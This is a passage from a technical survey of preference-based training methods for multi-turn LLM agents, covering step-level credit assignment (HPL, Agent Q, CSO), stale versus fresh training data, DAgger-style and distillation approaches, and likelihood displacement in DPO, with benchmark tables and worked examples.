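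| 7B model | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| HPL | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 |

HPL's advantage is large on ALFWorld, where a task can take 30 turns, and small on the other two tests, where the limit is 10. We would expect this if undeserved penalties cancel out better in short tasks than in long ones, though ALFWorld is also the only one of the three with an all-or-nothing reward.

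The way HPL divided the trajectories mattered less than the order in which it trained on them. Having GPT-4o divide them into meaningful subtasks gave the best overall average, 67.3, but cutting every three actions gave 66.3. HPL starts training with short groups of actions that differ clearly in value, then adds longer groups and closer comparisons. In a separate set of experiments, removing this ordering lowered the average from 67.8 to 65.3, so a good part of HPL's lead over ETO comes from the curriculum rather than from where it places the blame.

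Gao and colleagues also prove that groups can reduce noise while adding a small bias, but the proof has little bearing on these tasks, so the case for groups rests on the experiments. The proof assumes that later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and gives the group length needed to keep the bias below a chosen level. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, their $\beta$ of 0.3 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives groups of 637 actions.

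### Searching a tree of actions

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) compares actions that follow exactly the same history. On each web page, the agent proposes several actions, and a critic, the same language model with a different prompt, ranks them. A search procedure then decides which to try, favouring actions that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. When the agent finishes the run, the result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, updates the average success rate of every action along the way. An action's value is a weighted average of this success rate and the critic's ranking. When two actions on the same page differ enough in value, they become a preference pair, and DPO compares just those two actions.

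This avoids penalising any other step, but the agent has to be able to return to an earlier page and try something else. That is easy in a simulated shop. On a live website, the agent may be unable to undo an email or a payment, as Putta and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested the method on WebShop and on restaurant bookings through the live OpenTable website, with a different starting model for each. The table gives success rates.

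| Training | Search when tested | WebShop | OpenTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| RFT | No | 31.3% | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | No | 37.5% | 71.8% |
| Agent Q | No | 0.9 points above DPO | 81.7% |
| No Agent Q training | Yes | 48.4% | 84.3% |
| Agent Q | Yes | 50.5% | 95.4% |

(For DPO on WebShop, Putta and colleagues give 37.5% in their chart but 40.6% in their text. In the fifth row, the WebShop figure is for the starting model and the OpenTable figure is for the model after RFT.)

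Most of the rise from 28.6% to 50.5% on WebShop comes from letting the agent search during the test, rather than from step-level training. The starting model reaches 48.4% with search and no further training. Without search, training on step-level pairs beats training on whole-run pairs by less than a percentage point. Putta and colleagues attribute this small gap to the fact that WebShop runs average only 6.8 steps, so the model can learn which steps deserve credit from final outcomes alone.

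On OpenTable bookings, which take 13.9 steps on average, the step-level pairs raised the success rate by 9.9 points. About a third of that gain remained when the action values came from search outcomes alone. The rest depended on a language-model critic's rankings of the actions, which therefore contributed more than the measured success rates did.

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of the choice of pairs more cleanly. They left the agent unchanged and used DPO to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model to score actions. At each turn, the agent proposed five actions and took the one with the highest score. On WebShop, the agent's average reward was 0.30 without a scorer, 0.50 with one trained on whole-run pairs and 0.61 with one trained on step-level pairs. This shows that whole-run pairs carry some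 information about individual steps, and that step-level pairs carry more. The gap may differ in size when the agent itself is trained, because the scorer's task is to compare single actions, as step-level pairs do.

### Critical Step Optimization

Having a process reward model (PRM) score each step takes less compute than repeated rollouts. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, as the PRM. It scored every step against a detailed rubric, and they trained an 8B agent with DPO on the resulting pairs. The agent improved from 46.2% to 53.3% on the easiest questions in GAIA, but not at all on the two harder levels. This is probably because the PRM has to predict where an action will lead, which is harder in a long and difficult task.

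Their own method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), uses the PRM only to pick out suspicious steps and then checks each one by finishing the task:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the trainer keeps only its failures.
2. At every step of each failed run, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions.
3. The PRM scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
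4. The agent itself continues from each high-scoring alternative until the task ends.
5. If this run reaches the correct answer, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the agent's original action the rejected one.
6. DPO trains the agent on these single actions, given the history that led to them. The improved agent then makes new attempts for the next round.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both the stronger model and the PRM. Having the agent finish the run in step 4 matters because an alternative is only useful if the agent can follow it up, for example by interpreting the results of a clever query.

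In the shopping trip, CSO would probably produce a pair at turn six, with size 9 preferred over size 8. It might also produce one at turn seven, where the agent selects black and the stronger model suggests correcting the size first. IPR and HPL could not produce this second pair, because their comparisons always start from a point in an expert's run, and the expert never selects size 8. CSO starts from the agent's own failures, so it can teach the agent to recover from a mistake as well as to avoid it.

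Li and colleagues started with CK-Pro-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B already trained for agent tasks with supervised fine-tuning, and trained it further with five methods. They tested the resulting models on the 103 text-only GAIA questions and on XBench-DeepSearch.

| Method | GAIA, text only | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 35.9 | 23 |
| RFT | 34.9 | 20 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
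| Step-level DPO with a PRM | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself scored 62.1 and 41, so the agent remained well behind its teacher.

### What made the difference in CSO

Checking the outcomes mattered most. Training on all 4,126 pairs that the PRM had selected, without finishing the runs to check their outcomes, gave a score of 43.6 on GAIA, while training on the 671 pairs that passed the check gave 49.5. Using the outcome check without the PRM gave 1,967 pairs and a score of 48.5, so the PRM mainly reduces the number of pairs and rollouts.

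Li and colleagues say that CSO supervises only 16% of the steps. This figure appears to be the share of suspicious steps that passed the check (671 of 4,126). The share of all steps in the failed runs would be lower.

The score also depended on which model supplied the actions at the critical steps. The 49.5 came from using the stronger model's actions as preferred and the agent's as rejected. When both came from the stronger model, the score was 46.6, and when both came from the agent, it was 42.7. It makes sense that the agent's own errors are the better rejected examples, since those are the errors training has to correct. Using more alternatives per step helped up to a point. Three gave 46.6, and seven did no better than five.

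Li and colleagues tracked the methods over repeated rounds on the easiest GAIA questions. ETO improved at first but fell below the starting model by the third round. IPR levelled off at 56.4, while CSO reached 61.5 in the second round and stayed there in the third. Li and colleagues attribute ETO's decline to its penalties for good steps, which they say made the agent unlearn correct behaviour. That is plausible, but Song and colleagues saw a similar decline and attributed it to reusing the same tasks and expert runs.

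For the cost of preparing the data, Li and colleagues give these estimates for one round:

| Method | Tokens | Relative to step-level DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level DPO with a PRM | 141 million | 1.00 |
| CSO | 168 million | 1.19 |
| ETO | 212 million | 1.50 |

ETO uses the most tokens because it needs complete runs from the stronger model. The totals probably exclude the agent's own attempts, which all three methods need. At an average of 1,381 tokens per run, attempting 123,000 tasks would take 170 million tokens. Li and colleagues list the PRM's scoring and the verification runs as CSO's overhead, but don't mention the tokens for writing five alternatives at every step of every failed run, so CSO may use more tokens than the table suggests. The table also counts all tokens equally, although a token from a commercial model costs much more than one from an 8B model.

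### How strong is the evidence for CSO?

CSO answered 14 more of the 103 questions correctly than the starting model and 5 more than IPR. On a test of this size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, or about 5 questions. The improvement over the starting model is therefore fairly convincing, but the lead over IPR could be luck. On XBench-DeepSearch, CSO led the next best method by 4 questions out of 100. Li and colleagues based their results on three runs, which reduces the noise from the live web but not from having so few questions. CSO's first place on both tests is stronger evidence for it than either lead.

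The IPR baseline may also differ from the original method. Li and colleagues say in one place that it uses rewards from repeated rollouts, and in another that it treats steps from successful runs as good examples and the corresponding steps from failed runs as bad ones, which would be a cruder method.

Calling the steps "verified" is also a problem because a successful continuation shows only that the agent could still have completed the task from that point. The original action may not have caused the failure, since the agent might also have succeeded on a second try from the same action. Suppose the agent would complete a task 20% of the time from some point, whichever of several reasonable actions it took. Trying five alternatives would then produce at least one success 67% of the time, and the original action would look like a critical mistake. The PRM reduces this risk by passing over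 actions that look sound. A fuller check would also continue several times from the original action, as IPR does, but this would take more rollouts. Still, the 1,967 pairs that skipped the PRM did nearly as well as the 671, so these false alarms can't have done much damage.

About half of CSO's improvement didn't require the stronger model's actions. With both actions from the agent itself, CSO still gained 6.8 of the 13.6 points over the starting model, although the stronger model helped to choose the steps. On the 39 easiest questions, CSO also improved on the starting model with other teachers, but the two weaker ones gave it no lead over the IPR baseline. The starting model scored 46.2 and IPR 56.4, while CSO scored 61.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, 56.4 with the open model Qwen3-235B and 53.8 with GPT-4.1.

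Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the agent on the 671 preferred actions alone, so it isn't clear how much the rejected actions added beyond a small set of well-chosen demonstrations. They also ran no on-policy reinforcement learning, which they describe as costly and hampered by sparse rewards. Their results favour blaming specific steps over spreading the blame across the whole run, but they don't show whether an agent trained this way would match one trained on-policy.

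## Whether trajectories from another policy are good enough

CSO worked best when a stronger model supplied the preferred action and the agent supplied the rejected one, so half of each pair came from a policy other than the one being trained. Most offline data is off-policy to some degree, and how much this harms training depends on how far the agent's current behaviour has moved from the behaviour in the data.

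### What stored data can correct

A dataset covers a behaviour if the policy that produced the data had a reasonable chance of showing it. Preference training can correct mistakes the data covers, but it can also introduce mistakes the data doesn't contain.

Suppose every stored pair for turn six of the shopping trip contrasts size 9 with size 8. The reference policy almost never leaves the shop at that point, so no pair includes leaving.

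| Policy at turn six | Size 9 | Size 8 | Leaves the shop | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.40 | one in a million | 0 |
| Intended result | 0.90 | 0.10 | one in a million | 0.23 |
| Drifted result | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 6.3 |

The DPO loss is the same for the intended and the drifted result, because in both, size 9 has become six times more probable relative to size 8. On-policy training would reveal the difference immediately, because half of the new attempts would end without a purchase. A KL penalty would also reveal it, but only if the trainer computes the penalty on new attempts, and DPO computes its log-ratios only on stored runs.

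Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this problem into a theorem. (Their first author is not the Song of the ETO paper.) They measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can make a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ more probable than the policy that produced the data:

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

DPO's guarantee requires this condition to hold for every possible policy, with some constant $C_{\mathrm{all}}$. The guarantee for an online method with a KL penalty requires it only for policies within a limited divergence of the reference, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{all}}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the stored data. The gap in performance between the trained policy and the best possible one is at most proportional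 to $C_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\mathrm{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the online method.

The online method in this theorem scores its new replies with a reward model learned from the same stored pairs, and receives no new human judgements. Its advantage therefore comes from sampling and from a reward model whose scores have a fixed limit. An agent that can check its new attempts against a real outcome also gains new information, so it should benefit more.

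The theorem ranks the methods but doesn't show how large the gap between them is in practice. A language model gives every reply a nonzero probability, so $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ is finite but can be enormous. A run of 500 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and a policy that always produced this run would raise $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ to about $10^{23}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that $C_{\mathrm{near}}$ can also be large, because a modest average divergence still allows a huge probability ratio on a rare reply.

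Their practical remedy, HyPO, trains on stored pairs with DPO and adds a KL penalty computed on new, unlabelled samples. In summarising forum posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and its divergence from the reference model was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. So some of the benefit of new samples comes from using them to detect and penalise the policy's drift. An agent would still need an environment to generate such samples, but their outcomes would not need to be checked.

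### The same data in a different order

The main experiments that directly varied data freshness used single-turn tasks, such as writing summaries, chat replies and maths solutions, and did not train agents that act over many turns.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models with 770 million parameters on four preference datasets using IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between two replies. The offline models learned from stored pairs of replies, while the online models learned from pairs of their own new replies, ranked by a preference model trained on the stored pairs. At the same divergence from the starting model, the online models generally won more comparisons, and their best scores were higher on all four datasets.

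Online training may work better simply because it provides a wider range of replies. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline. The pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly in their original order, but once shuffled they were little better than the ordinary offline data, except on one chat dataset, where they came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply as the shuffling increased. A pair seems to be most useful around the time when the model would write such replies itself.

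This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem. The shuffled dataset covers the replies that the online model wrote during training, but a model that learns from them in another order changes differently and can start writing replies that the dataset doesn't cover.

Tang and colleagues also tested a dataset of high-quality replies, in which both replies in each pair came from the finished online model. That model was far better than the starting model, but offline training on the dataset improved the starting model only slightly. In the more useful datasets, at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model or something close to it. For agents, this is evidence against pairing two expert-level runs and for ETO's design, in which every pair includes one of the agent's own attempts.

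Two of their other results suggest that the order of the data matters less in some settings. When the models only imitated the better reply in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so stale data may harm training with a preference loss more than it harms imitation. As the models grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed on two of three tasks, although the gap between online training and training on ordinary offline data closed more slowly.

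### When freshness matters most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when training still works on stale data. They used 64 samples for each update and varied how many samples the model generated at once. When it generated 64, every update used samples from the current model, but when it generated 256, the last of the four updates used samples from a model three updates old.

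How much fresh samples helped depended on how likely the starting model was to write good replies. In one test the reward favoured the shortest possible replies, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO learned faster and did better with fresher samples. In another, the reward favoured replies of about average length, and freshness made almost no difference. Fresh samples helped more when the stored preference data differed greatly from the starting model's own replies. They also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on more realistic preferences about chat replies.

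Updating several times on the same samples was less harmful. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's clipping. A method that only imitated the best of several replies improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

The same study also tested DPO on pairs of the current model's own replies. When good replies were rare at the start, this beat offline DPO, PPO and imitation of the model's best new replies. When good replies were already common, all the methods did about equally well. Fresh samples and the penalty on bad replies therefore seem to help in different ways, and a trainer can combine them.

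For agents, this suggests that stored attempts are enough to make a shopping agent choose size 9 more reliably if it already does so 60% of the time. They are less likely to teach it to review its basket before paying if it almost never does that, because few stored runs would contain an example. Fine-tuning the agent on expert demonstrations before preference training would make the habit more common, which is another reason to do it.

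### Regenerating the pairs during training

A trainer can also refresh the data at intervals. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* calls this semi-online DPO. It works as follows:

1. Copy the current model's weights to a second copy that generates replies.
2. Have this copy answer the prompts for the next $s$ updates, score the replies and form preference pairs.
3. Make $s$ DPO updates on these pairs.
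4. Copy the new weights across and repeat.

With $s = 1$ this is online DPO, because every update uses replies from the latest model. If the trainer never copies its new weights to the model that generates replies, it is offline DPO on the starting model's replies. All the experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In maths, each pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one. In chat, a reward model picked the best and worst replies. The table gives accuracy on three maths tests and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, with GPT-4o as judge.

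| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement in maths and about a quarter of it in chat. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so this shortfall is due entirely to not generating new pairs during training. Data from a different model could make the shortfall larger.

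Refreshing the pairs every 100 updates was enough to recover all the lost performance in maths. Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same, so in these experiments fresh data mattered much more than the choice between the two loss functions.

The safe interval depends on the task. In chat, $s = 100$ made training too unstable. Just 32 updates covered all 1,000 chat prompts, so the model would have trained on the same pairs about three times before each refresh. The number of updates is also a poor measure of staleness, because a higher learning rate moves the model further per update. This may be why PPO learned more slowly from samples three updates old in Tajwar and colleagues' test, while DPO still worked with pairs up to 99 updates old here.

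ETO lies between offline and semi-online training because it refreshes only the failed attempt in each pair, and only between rounds. Its decline in later rounds is consistent with this partial refresh. *Bridging Offline and Online* suggests that semi-online training would suit agents well, since a model could keep training while its long attempts are still running. However, the paper's experiments did not include agents.

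### From single replies to agent runs

Stale data probably harms agents more than models that write a single reply. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between the situations a model reaches and the actions it takes in them. In a single reply, the situations are the prompt and the model's own unfinished text. An agent's situations also include web pages and error messages that depend on its earlier actions. If training changes the agent's choice on 5% of turns, the new agent would follow a stored 20-turn run to the end only 36% of the time.

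Few experiments with agents directly test whether trajectories from another policy are good enough. *RAGEN* compared new and reused attempts, but it used reinforcement-learning losses. A recent study of preference training gives a more specific reason for caution.

In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 6,196 runs in which an agent used search tools to answer questions about images. They removed or merged redundant steps in several ways, then made preference pairs that favoured the edited run over the original. Both runs in a pair reached the same final answer, so DPO was meant to teach the agent to use fewer steps rather than to answer more questions correctly. In Critical-Path, the most aggressive method, they used a language model to decide whether to delete each middle step.

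When Chen and colleagues applied DPO to a model they had fine-tuned on the original runs, the Critical-Path pairs made training diverge. The resulting agent overflowed its context window, so they could not score it. When they applied DPO with the same pairs to a model fine-tuned on the Critical-Path runs, training was stable, and average accuracy on four tests rose from 44.3% to 45.9%.

They conclude that training on the pairs had moved the first model away from its own distribution. The comparison supports this, since a model already close to the preferred runs could learn from them safely. But distance may not be the only reason training diverged. Critical-Path produced 4,446 pairs, while the other ways of editing, which did not make training diverge, produced between 986 and 1,322. Critical-Path also sometimes deleted steps whose facts the agent still used later, so the preferred runs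 could teach it to cite sources it had never read.

Training on these pairs was stable, but they were still not worth using. The model fine-tuned on the original runs scored 48.4% without any preference training, 2.5 points more than the Critical-Path model scored after DPO. Fine-tuning a model on the preferred runs first can prevent a mismatch, but the model also learns the faults in those runs.

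### Letting a teacher take some of the turns

An expert's runs show the right actions, but not in the situations the agent reaches, where the agent often acts wrongly. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the expert's actions for those situations. The agent and the expert share control of each run, and the expert says what it would do in every situation that comes up. The trainer adds these answers to a growing dataset, retrains the agent on all of it and gradually gives the agent full control. In the older theory, errors then grow in proportion to a task's length rather than its square.

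*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to software repair. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the student gets more of the turns as training proceeds. The teacher writes the action it would take at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on those actions with the ordinary SFT loss. In another version, named after the later method AggreVaTe, the student begins each run and the teacher takes over partway through.

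In the shopping trip, the student might select size 8 at turn six. The teacher would then write an action for turn seven that switches to size 9, and the student would train on this correction in the situation where the correction is needed. The failed choice is therefore useful, even though DAgger never directly lowers its probability.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. Li and colleagues tested them on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

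| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students solved about 20 more tasks than the SFT students at the smaller size and about 30 more at the larger. With 466 tasks, a score near 27% has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller lead could partly be luck, but the DAgger-style students did better at both sizes.

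The GRPO results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO used 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and the models had not first imitated successful runs. With success rates near 10%, many groups of attempts would contain no success. Li and colleagues didn't include preference training in their comparison.

They also measured distribution shift directly, by letting the 4B student work on 100 tasks and calculating how far its choices diverged from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but then rose to 0.126, so further imitation of the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in those situations. With either of the mixed methods, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

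Still, the quality and quantity of the data can matter more than which model takes the turns. The 8B model in *SWE-Lego* was trained only by imitation, but with a much larger teacher and many more tasks, and it reached 42.2% on the full version of this test.

### On-policy distillation

DAgger's teacher writes actions, but a teacher can also score the ones the student has already written. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task alone, and the teacher calculates how probable it would have made each of the student's tokens. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher's policy and $m_k$ marking the tokens that the student wrote, the loss is

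$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k} m_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})}{\pi_T(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})}\right].$$

This is the same KL divergence that keeps a policy close to its reference, but with the teacher as the reference and no reward.

If the student gives size 8 a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that choice adds $\log 40$, or 3.7, to the loss. A search to which both give the same probability adds nothing. The student therefore learns which click was wrong without waiting for the run to end, and without preference pairs or repeated rollouts. The training signal is as dense as in SFT, but the data comes from the student's current policy, as in GRPO.

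However, the student learns from the teacher's judgement instead of the outcome, so it also learns the teacher's mistakes. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's written actions.

Another problem is that a weak student's attempts go wrong early, so the teacher scores many steps of a run that has little chance of succeeding. Li and colleagues tested a 4B student on 100 SWE-bench tasks after 3,000 training samples with each method. It solved 13% of the tasks with on-policy distillation and 20% with the DAgger-style method, in which the teacher's turns kept early runs from going wrong.

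Developers now use on-policy distillation in released agents. According to Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the company trained this open model first with SFT, then with distillation, in which the larger model Muse Spark scored the smaller model's own attempts, and finally with reinforcement learning. Meta found that reinforcement learning consistently gave better results after the distillation stage than directly after SFT.

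DAgger and on-policy distillation both need a teacher that can choose better actions than the student in the situations the student encounters. A developer training the strongest available agent may have no such teacher. Fresh data must then come from the agent's own attempts, with their outcomes checked. The developer can use these attempts for GRPO or to build regularly refreshed preference pairs.

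## How lowering the probability of failures can damage the agent

DPO's loss falls when the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected run widens, even if both runs become less likely. This happens with both stored and freshly sampled pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this problem likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

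### A lower loss and a less likely success

Suppose the reference policy gives the successful shopping run a log-probability of −40 and the failed run −42. After some training, the figures are −45 and −60. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is

$$0.1 \times \big[(-45+40) - (-60+42)\big] = 0.1 \times (-5 + 18) = 1.3,$$

and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.24. But the successful run is now $e^5$, or about 150, times less likely than before. The failed run is about 66 million times less likely, which accounts for all of the improvement in the loss.

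How much this 5-nat drop in the run's total log-probability matters depends on which tokens it comes from. If it is spread evenly over 500 tokens, each token becomes about 1% less probable, and the agent may only word its rationales differently. If it all comes from the click on size 9, the probability of that click falls from 0.60 to 0.004.

The probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1, so any probability these two runs lose goes to other runs. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the runs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, the shopping agent might make the same purchase in different words, which would be benign, or leave the shop, which would be catastrophic.

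Any training that changes the policy lowers the average log-probability of runs sampled from the reference policy, because the log-ratio averaged over those runs can never be positive. The successful runs among them can still become more likely, as a trainer would want.

### From single words to agents

In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

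This happens because the model's output layer holds a vector for each token, and a DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes most of what makes "No" a refusal, and the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own replies. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

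Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that pairs with nearly identical wording were to blame. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of pairs sorted by similarity of wording, it did not predict which groups suffered. Similarity inside the model did. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over all the positions in the preferred and rejected responses. Their score is

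$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \lVert s_w \rVert^2,$$

and pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred response's probability more. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because a longer response adds more terms to $s_l$. Failed agent runs are often longer too.

Later work found the effect well beyond these settings. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that preferred responses also become less likely on prompts the model did not train on. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward (its log-ratio times $\beta$) rose at first and then fell to about 2, while the rejected response's reached −25. The preferred response was still more likely than before training, but nearly all of the gap between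 the two rewards came from the rejected response becoming less likely.

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), which tested DPO with 16 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. In the reported runs, a negative reward for the preferred side coincided with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills the model already had, even when the margin was large. The best agent came from a setting that kept this reward positive. A trainer who monitors only the loss or the margin would miss this sign of forgetting.

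### Why agents are exposed

When failed runs are longer than successful ones, a model can lower the loss by making both less likely. Suppose the successful run has 500 tokens and the failed one 1,500, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The log-probability of the successful run falls by 5 nats and that of the failed run by 15, so the gap widens by 10 nats and the loss falls to 0.31, even though the model has learned nothing about the task.

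Even a small decline of this kind can break tool calls, because a call with a missing bracket fails, while a chat reply with an odd word is still readable. If a run needs ten calls of 30 tokens each, and the agent gets each token right 99.99% of the time, every call is well formed in 97% of runs. At 99% per token, that falls to 5%. This change lowers the log-probability of getting every call right by about 3 nats, which is less than the successful run lost in the example.

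Tasks with few correct answers are also at greater risk, because displaced probability is more likely to move to a wrong answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning. Choosing a size on the product page is such a task, since only one size is right.

Finally, the two runs contain many of the same actions. Identical opening turns cancel exactly, but later turns often repeat an action in a slightly different context. If the model represents the two contexts similarly, penalising the action in the failed run also lowers its probability in the successful one. Pairs of single actions, such as clicks on size 9 and size 8 after the same history, are even more alike. This similarity may have contributed to the collapse of ETO's step-level variant on WebShop, which Song and colleagues blamed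 on inaccurate labels. A lower learning rate and larger $\beta$ prevented the collapse, but these changes would have reduced both displacement and the harm from inaccurate labels, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the remedies change

The table shows how several modified losses change in the worked example, where the successful run has 500 tokens and the failed run has 1,500. A loss that rises would push training away from this outcome.

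| Loss | Change to DPO | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | None | 0.69 → 0.24 |
| Larger $\beta$ (0.5) | Multiplies both log-ratios by five | 0.69 → 0.002 |
| Added likelihood loss | Adds the preferred run's average loss per token | 0.77 → 0.33 |
| Length normalisation | Divides each log-ratio by the run's length (with $\beta$ raised to 50) | 0.69 → 0.64 |
| DPO-Positive | Penalises a fall in the preferred run's probability (weight 5) | 0.69 → 1.46 |
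| BDPO | Limits the credit for suppressing the rejected run | 0.69 → 0.93 |
| KTO | Scores each run separately | 1.00 → 0.76 |

Agents need to imitate successful runs before DPO, and the agent in *Agentic-DPO* fell to zero without this stage. But imitation does not change the DPO loss, and it does not prevent displacement, in which the probability of the preferred responses also falls. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. DPO alone reached 61.8% accuracy, and imitation followed by DPO reached 60.3%. The probability of the correct solutions fell in both cases, and more sharply after imitation.

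Their remedy was to keep imitating during preference training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{|e_w|},$$

where $|e_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response and $\alpha$ was 1. This raised accuracy to 73.1%, compared with 65.2% for imitating the correct solutions alone, and three more rounds with new pairs brought it to 81.6%. Imitation alone had also made the incorrect solutions more probable, since they resemble the correct ones. For agents, the best evidence for the added term is IPR, which did much worse on WebShop without it.

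Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the likelihood term pushes up the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so training can drift into plain imitation and overfit. That is true when the likelihood loss is summed over tokens. Pang and colleagues divide it by length, so for a 500-token run the term's weight would be 0.002, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. Using their $\alpha$ to train an agent may therefore give too little protection against a fall in the preferred response's probability.

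A larger $\beta$ limits the damage by making the loss flatten out at a smaller gap. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of 2.6 nats gives the same margin as 13 nats at 0.1. If the log-probabilities of the two runs fell in the same proportion as before, the successful run would be 2.7 times less likely instead of 150 times. But a policy that stays this close to the reference also has less room to improve.

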